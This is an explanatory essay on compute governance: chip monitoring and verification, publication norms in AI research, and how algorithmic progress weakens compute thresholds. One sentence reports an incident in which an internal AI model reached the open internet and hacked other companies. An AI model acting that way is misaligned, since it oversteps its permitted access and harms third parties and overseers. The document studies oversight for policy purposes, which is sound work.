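# Publishing AI research when computing power is monitored

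## Why publication matters when computing power is monitored

Compute governance means steering AI development through the hardware it depends on. "Compute" can refer to either a stock of chips or the total number of operations they perform. Governments would track AI chips, monitor the data centres that house them, and limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Researchers have proposed these measures because they fear that some future systems could help people build biological weapons or slip out of human control, and because they think a very large training run is difficult to hide.

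A model's capability depends on methods as well as chips, and AI researchers publish many of their methods. Even a government that knew where every chip was would struggle to enforce a limit on training if a hidden project could read in a journal how to get the same model from half the hardware. But published research is also one of the few ways for people outside an AI laboratory to check what the laboratory is doing and judge whether the limit is sensible.

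### Compute, algorithms and data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical ingredients of AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text and images, from which a model learns. Algorithms, including the model's design and training procedure, are the instructions for what the chips do with the data. Compute is the processing power that carries out those instructions. All three need skilled people. Training produces a set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

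Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. An H100 working at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

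Large numbers of AI chips are hard to overlook, and this is most of the case for regulating chips rather than something else. A large cluster fills a data centre and uses a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and a chip can be in only one country at a time. Its speed and memory can be measured. Sastry and colleagues point out that the supply chain is also narrow, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) adds that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres.

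None of this is true of a training method, which fits in a few pages, can be copied without removing the original, and can't be taken back from people who have read it. Its discovery may also leave little trace in the hardware. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available. An inspector monitoring only chips that year would have had no reason to investigate. Datasets are almost as easy to copy as papers.

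An algorithmic insight is a piece of knowledge about how to build or train AI, as distinct from a trained model. Such insights add up to algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Analysts measure hardware and algorithms together as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. If a new method doubles efficiency, 1,000 chips do the work that previously took 2,000, but an inspector counting chips would not detect the change.

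### A generic monitoring regime

The proposals differ in strictness but follow a common pattern. Chip makers report what they produce, and a registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips then go only to approved buyers or monitored buildings. Chips already sold are harder to track. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave few records, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some states will not want foreigners counting the chips in their military data centres.

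Next, the owners of any cluster above a certain size declare it, or move the chips to a place where inspectors can watch them. A declared site is a data centre or laboratory that inspectors know about and that is open to agreed monitoring. A covert programme is AI development that a state or company hides from inspectors in breach of the agreement. Small clusters are usually exempt. Sastry and colleagues recommend this to protect privacy and spare ordinary users, but it is safe only if nobody can build anything dangerous on a small cluster, and algorithmic progress makes that less likely to hold.

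Inspectors check what the chips at declared sites are doing. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes two tasks for inspectors. They must confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the operator claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. The paper lists six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that record such things as power draw. The other three depend on people and are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

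All this supports the central rule, the compute threshold. If a training run would use more than a set amount of compute, the developer must report it, get approval for it, or not carry it out, depending on the version of the rule. In the version Barnett describes, states prohibit training above the threshold but let people keep using existing models. Under a licensing version, a developer could carry out a large run after meeting certain conditions. Critics worry that licensing would shield the biggest companies from competition.

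Barnett's version adds an element from a draft agreement by MIRI researchers, in which states also limit research that would undermine the threshold. Restricted research is research that an agreement bans or allows only under monitoring. Barnett thinks some restriction is probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions are not standard, and none of the twelve policy mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues outline is a ban on research.

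A newer proposal would restrict training partly through chip design, reducing the need for inspection. In an interview with Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), two of the proposal's co-authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a pause of perhaps ten years in which factories would stop making chips suited to training and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones, so inspectors would have less need to check how new chips were being used.

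### What exists in late 2026

Governments already practise one part of this by controlling who may buy chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which the same article describes as second-tier. Export controls affect where compute accumulates, but they do not limit what an American company may train at home.

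Reporting thresholds have a shorter and less steady record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to report very large clusters. It did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

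A cap on training, an international chip registry and routine inspection of workloads remain proposals. Nautilus reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far been willing to slow AI through regulation. The American government does have a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. After a meeting in early December, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Letting an outside auditor see a laboratory's work is a real change, but the commitments Reuters lists concern how models behave and do not limit how much compute the companies use.

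The tools for checking such a limit are not ready either. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblower schemes and interviews could start with little preparation, but that the technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) profiles a small group of engineers who have since been working on the problem. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, posted in December by the LessWrong blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), also concludes that the tools are not ready, and that a treaty signed now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. He disclaims expertise, so his view deserves modest weight, but it agrees with the RAND paper, and Barnett also names disconnecting chips as the last resort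 where states do not trust the monitoring.

Diplomacy has moved faster than the engineering, but not very far. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI when he returned, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what they would be or when negotiators would settle them.

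Bessent's headline result was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the countries to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but nothing like comprehensive governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, noted that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Governments at that stage are a long way from letting a rival's inspectors count their chips. Researchers are nonetheless studying how far the two countries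 could cooperate on verification, which is the subject of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in late November.

### What a laboratory can disclose, and to whom

Publication means releasing findings to anyone. Disclosure also includes releasing them only to a limited audience, such as inspectors or rival laboratories. A laboratory has at least six different things it could release, and much of the argument about openness goes wrong because people treat "AI research" as a single thing.

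| Item | Use to an outside checker | Use to a covert programme |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | Explain how a model got so good on the declared compute | Cut the number of chips it needs |
| Code | Allows others to repeat a run and compare results | Saves engineering time and fills in details that papers omit |
| Training data | Helps show whether the declared run could have produced the model | Saves the work of collecting and cleaning it |
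| Model weights | Permit direct testing of the model | Supply a finished model, with no training run |
| Capability results | Show what a given amount of compute now buys | Show that a goal is within reach |
| Safety findings | Provide grounds for judging the safeguards | Often little, unless they reveal how to remove safeguards or raise capability |

Publishing weights is the extreme case, because a threshold on training does not stop someone who already has the trained model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, yet a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once copies may exist, no state can prove to another that it has deleted them all.

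Who receives information matters as much as what is disclosed. Publication lets the most people check a claim, including academics and journalists whom no government picked, but it can't be undone. Rival laboratories are best able to spot an implausible claim, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to use what they learn. Inspectors are a narrower audience, but under an international agreement some of them would work for a rival state, which might itself be running a covert programme. Baker and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into methods that would let an inspector confirm a claim about a model without taking away the model, its data or its code. Even information that stays with a regulator could be stolen, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a collection of sensitive facts about compute makes a good target for spies.

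Confidential inspections also can't settle whether the limit on training operations is set at the right level. Baker and colleagues stress that this takes a separate analysis, even when inspectors have proved that a laboratory stayed under the limit. The right level depends on what the best current methods can achieve with a given amount of compute, and outside scientists can study that only if they know what the methods are.

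### The same paper in two hands

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory declares a run of half that size, but its model performs as well as rival models trained at the cap. Inspectors must decide whether the laboratory found a better method or used chips it did not declare. The laboratory then publishes a paper describing a technique that halves the compute needed for training. University researchers find that the technique works on small models, which makes it much more likely that the laboratory did find a better method, though savings on small models do not always carry over to large ones. They also point out that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can now achieve what used to take 2 × 10²⁶, so the treaty's cap is looser than its drafters intended.

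A covert programme can also learn the technique from the paper. Before publication, it would have needed about 29,000 H100-equivalents to match, within 100 days, a model trained at the cap. Now it needs about 14,500, with half the electricity and half as many purchases to conceal. If the laboratory had shown the technique only to inspectors, the covert programme would have gained nothing unless someone leaked or stole it. But the university researchers could not have tested the technique, and everyone else would have had to take the inspectors' word that the laboratory was honest and the cap was sound.

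## How publication norms in AI developed and what laboratories disclose now

The main theory about publishing potentially harmful AI research comes from two papers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one on misuse and the other on competition between developers. Neither was written with treaty-breaking training projects in mind, but most of the reasoning applies to them.

### Who gains from a published finding

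Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing risky research will cause more misuse than it prevents. Such research can help both attackers and defenders, so the answer depends on which group it helps more. They set aside the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, and treat their answer as one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

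An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it himself or by getting it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this, because they want researchers to ask what the whole field should decide.

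The attacker must also be able to use what he reads. Some attackers don't follow the scientific literature or wouldn't understand it. A few papers contain everything an attacker needs, but others are useless without a lot of money and expertise. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a forger can learn what he has to evade by studying a detector's design.

Publication therefore most helps those who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A deep insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford the training run.

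The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will look for a fix once they know about the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software favors defenders on all of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is even worse for defenders, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

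Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, though they had no measurements of that fraction.

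### Openness and races

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered a different danger, that openness could intensify competition and discourage safety work. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the front. In his example, a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. A developer two years ahead of its rivals could build it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the mechanism. Competition also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

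A cap on compute is one way to restore the option of pausing, because it holds back rivals too. Bostrom argued in 2016 that openness about algorithms makes compute relatively more important, and that governments can control compute to some extent, whereas a secret breakthrough could happen inside any one company. This bears on whether a cap can work, because if everyone knew the same methods, the number of chips each developer had would be a fair guide to what it could build.

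But openness also helps small groups, which no longer have to discover everything themselves. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

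If each researcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding any given idea and a project needs five, a lone researcher has about a 3 per cent chance of finding them all, while a group of ten has more than 99 per cent. If four of the five ideas are already in the literature, the lone researcher's chance rises to 50 per cent and the group's hardly changes. A covert programme has to stay small to stay hidden, so it resembles the lone researcher.

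Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good, and that outsiders could correct developers who fool themselves about how safe their systems are. He worried about developers being open about science and source code, and possibly about capabilities. He expected a small increase in openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development.

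### A covert programme as the attacker

The finding here is a training method that halves the compute needed for a given result. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the attacker is a state or company training a model on hidden chips, and the defenders are the inspectors and the other parties to the agreement.

Even if a method is not published, a state with a strong AI industry might discover it, and any state might steal it. A covert programme with fewer researchers and little compute to spare for experiments probably would not discover it. But it could probably use the method, since anyone able to run thousands of chips in secret presumably employs competent engineers. Many covert programmes would therefore be able to use a method that they would probably not discover themselves.

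Once a programme has learned a more efficient training method, governments cannot take it away in the way a software company can fix a bug with an update. They can lower the compute threshold, but they would have to renegotiate it, and the lower limit would affect honest developers who had complied with the old one. Someone already cheating would ignore both limits, so a lower threshold helps against a covert programme only if inspectors can also find smaller clusters.

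An efficiency method is therefore more like the centrifuge blueprint than the software flaw. Publishing it does warn the defenders that their threshold is too loose, but a laboratory could give that warning in less detail. It could announce that it had halved its training compute without explaining how, although outsiders could not then test the claim.

### From open papers to closed reports

In 2016 Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and posted papers online, sometimes with the code. Their employers had good commercial reasons to allow this. Talented young researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a company that forbade it would have struggled to hire them. Companies that do original research also keep the skills they need to understand and use other people's work. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies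 go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, describes technology companies attracting academics by promising they could keep publishing. Google published its Transformer paper during this period, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its plan a "staged release" and presented it as an experiment in responsible disclosure. That term comes from computer security, where researchers tell the software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

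OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, which generates fake news, and published the code, arguing that defenders need to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous, then argued that their dangers were a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly in reply, arguing that these critics relied on the special case of software, where a patch is usually available. Still, the Brown students showed that withholding weights achieves little if other people know the method and can afford the training run.

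The next attempt at shared rules came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) has six recommendations, all voluntary:

1. Researchers should say more in their papers about what the work contributes, what might follow from it and how much compute it used.
2. They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of their research.
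3. Research leaders should consider those consequences early, before a project is finished.
4. They should commend staff who point out harmful ones.
5. Conferences and journals should have reviewers assess how seriously authors have engaged with the consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

The white paper argues for reporting compute partly because the figure shows what resources a malicious group would need to train a similar model. The figure would also help anyone trying to set a compute threshold. On its project page, the Partnership on AI lists alternatives to immediate publication, such as setting a later date, waiting until safeguards exist, or sharing the work only with trusted researchers. It also warns that a company could use talk of responsible publication as cover for protecting its intellectual property.

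Companies became more secretive, mostly for commercial reasons. In 2020 OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 and details of its training and data. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition as well as safety. By February 2024, according to Albergotti, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told him that big companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked.

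### What laboratories disclose now

In the spring of 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its competitive position. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* both relay the story, and ITdaily adds that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The details come from unnamed staff, but DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, while saying that it still shares a lot of research.

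According to ITdaily, the blocked papers included sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that vets papers for commercial damage will keep some efficiency methods from a covert programme, at least for a while, but it will also suppress evidence that outside checkers want and that would be of little use to anyone training a model in secret.

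The wider trend is also towards secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the main developers on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index used new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. Four years earlier, the Partnership on AI had asked researchers to report their compute. Many companies publish test results, but the index found weaknesses in how fully they explain their methods and in whether others can reproduce the results.

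Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models are now the least transparent, and that their developers disclose little about how they trained them.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose somewhat more, and as a group they score above the average in the transparency index. They include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and DeepSeek has also published papers on its training methods. But Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, describe public disclosure about the science of AI development as minimal for open and closed models alike. Both can be true, because a developer can score above the average of 40 and still leave out a great deal. A covert programme can therefore download a finished model even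 when outside scientists cannot find out what data or compute went into it.

In November 2026 OpenAI went against the trend when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives a score of about 0.76 for a more recent model. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability given to the correct next word or fragment rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for that model. The article notes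 that laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets, and that no comparable ones are available from OpenAI's rivals.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they reach a set milestone in monitoring their models. Unlike a cap on FLOP, a perplexity limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved, because better methods lower a model's log-perplexity just as extra chips do. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute for much the same reason.

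Thezvi also points out two weaknesses in the measure. Scores depend on how a developer divides up text and which data it uses, so laboratories are hard to compare. The measure also doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but score about the same, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period at later stages. In any case, a covert programme would not submit its model for measurement.

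OpenAI's figures are an example of what Bostrom called openness about capabilities. They show outsiders how fast the models are improving without explaining how to build one. Even this may do harm, since Bostrom cites a simple model in which developers race harder when they know more about each other's capabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. The figures don't show how much each contributed, which regulators would need to know when setting a compute threshold.

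### The argument over renewed disclosure

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want companies to disclose much more. They are concerned that AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. If this makes progress much faster, governments may get little warning, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The authors list five kinds of information to share:

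- the science of AI, such as how capability grows with resources and how much recent progress came from compute, data or better algorithms
- how well AI systems perform research tasks such as coding and running experiments
- each company's own use of AI in research, including how often humans step in, how it divides its compute and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred
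- the documents that set out how a model is supposed to behave.

For the first three, Fist and colleagues rely on persuasion. They want employees to press their managers, and industry bodies to restore the norm under which OpenAI published the details of GPT-3. They recommend legal mandates only for risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour, along with protection for whistleblowers. Existing law requires little. California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks, but Fist and colleagues say neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

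Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose their research. Finding an idea costs far more than copying it, and Bostrom cites a long-standing view in economics that companies invest less in research when they can't keep the results to themselves. A company that discloses when its competitors don't also puts itself at a disadvantage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that big companies try to avoid the lowest scores but have little incentive to earn high ones. Researchers, however, want to publish. ITdaily reports that one of them told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer", and some left DeepMind over it.

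Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical worries are manageable. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. They would make an exception for breakthroughs that companies outside the United States lack.

This argument assumes that others would have the information even if it were not published, which may well be true of the leading companies. It is much weaker for a covert programme, which might have far less expertise. The list includes the best way to divide compute between the stages of training, which could save a hidden project many operations. By contrast, a checker could learn a great deal from a company's total compute, its incidents and the gap between its internal and public models, none of which would help anyone learn how to train a model. Under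 a compute cap, the exception should depend on whether a finding reduces the number of chips a hidden project needs, rather than on whether foreign companies already know it.

Outside researchers also need enough computing power to check what companies disclose. Zhang told Albergotti that researchers at Stanford, a rich university, often complain of having too little compute for their doctoral work. At the time, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was asking Congress to fund large-scale public compute. Without such a resource, most university scientists could not test a newly published training method at full scale, though a rival laboratory could.

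## How algorithmic progress erodes a limit on computing power

A single published method that halves the computing power needed for training weakens a compute threshold once. But AI researchers find new savings every year, and the savings multiply. If progress continues at a steady rate, a capability that now requires one of the world's largest data centres will eventually require only a few servers. The date is easy to calculate if the rate is known, but estimates of the rate range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year, and they don't all measure the same thing.

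### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, and that better methods divide this figure by *r* every year. After *t* years the training run takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*^*t*

The capability slips under a compute threshold *T* when *C*(*t*) = *T*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*T*) / ln(*r*)

The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A capability that needs that much compute would need only 10²⁴ FLOP if methods became 100 times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year (*r* = 3), that takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

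Most proposals exempt small clusters, so it also matters when better algorithms would let one of those clusters do the same training. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as assumed earlier, they perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is one five-hundredth of 10²⁶.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*r*) | Years until 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ | Years until sixteen H100s could do it in a one-year run |
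|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column gives the time until the small cluster could start, and the run itself then takes another year.

These figures rest on the generous assumptions that algorithmic progress continues at a constant rate and that the rate is the same for small clusters as for large ones, although some gains appear only at large scale. The figures also depend on the chips running all year without serious interruption and having enough memory for the model, and on their operators having suitable data, knowing how to use it, and learning every new method as soon as anyone does.

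Relaxing the last assumption shows how much secrecy could slow a covert programme. If the programme learns each method a year late, every figure in the table increases by a year. If it never learns some methods, its *r* is lower than the field's.

### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers infer algorithmic progress rather than observing it directly. They usually measure how much AI capability grew, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit the remainder to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Because the estimate of algorithmic progress is a remainder, it includes any error in measuring compute or capability.

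The figure people cite most is a threefold improvement each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which the research organisation Epoch AI summarises in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a standard equation for a model's loss *L*, its average error in predicting text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each weight and each piece of data becomes more effective as methods improve, so the effective model size grows as *N*e^(*at*) and the effective amount of data as *D*e^(*bt*). Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of *r* = e^(*a*+*b*)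 each year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study that fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

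This is a historical average for pretraining, and it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower once the assumption is corrected.

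In December 2025 Ho and another group of colleagues published a higher estimate, a factor of about 6 a year. They combined many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single capability score and assumed that the score equals *k* log(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they measured how scores rose with compute within families of models, each built by one developer in similar ways. They then calculated *b* for every other model and measured how fast it rose.

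The weak point is the estimate of *k*, which uses only twelve models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the family, the result ranges from 2 to 50 a year. Two other methods in the same paper gave central estimates of 10 and 20.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI. Scher divided a capability index, which averages ten benchmarks, into levels. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then drew a line through these models. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his confidence in each level gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

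Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and counted some gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason through problems. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later model performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold in a year.

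Scher's method is sensitive to odd cases, however. One level gave a rate of about 30,000 a year and another gave 2. The first model to reach the level with the higher rate was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Scher agrees that nobody improved the algorithms tenfold in a week, but the trend line for that level is still very steep without Grok 3.

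Commenters also objected that newer models score well partly because their developers train them for the tests. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, lower than his headline figure, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. One critic turned down his offer of a bet but predicted that the compute needed to reach a particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year. The critic added that this measure would tend to overstate real catch-up progress.

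### Catching up and moving the frontier

The MIRI figures are high partly because they measure catch-up progress, which Scher distinguishes from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that someone has already achieved. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can build with a given amount of compute.

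Unlike the leader, a developer that is catching up knows from the start that the goal is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader reached it. It can also use the leader's model to produce training data, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which the saving would have been impossible.

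This affects which row of the table applies to a treaty. If a covert programme wants to match a model that people can already use or download, the catch-up rates apply, and a threshold may last only a year or two. But if governments set the threshold low enough that nobody has yet trained the dangerous model, a covert programme has no such model to imitate and must rely on general improvements in method, so the lower rates are probably a better guide. A threshold should therefore last longer if governments adopt it before a dangerous capability exists, though others can start catching up once any declared laboratory has trained the model.

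### Estimates from 2026

Ho reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was an improvement of about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He admitted that the evidence was poor, but thought that several different approaches all supported an improvement of at least several-fold a year. In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year.

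Ho also raised a problem with his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year implies about a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports this with an experiment comparing models and datasets from 2019 with recent ones. On a simple reading of the result, most progress in pretraining up to 2024 came from collecting and filtering data better. If so, a government worried about published research would have to consider datasets and filtering methods as well as papers on model design.

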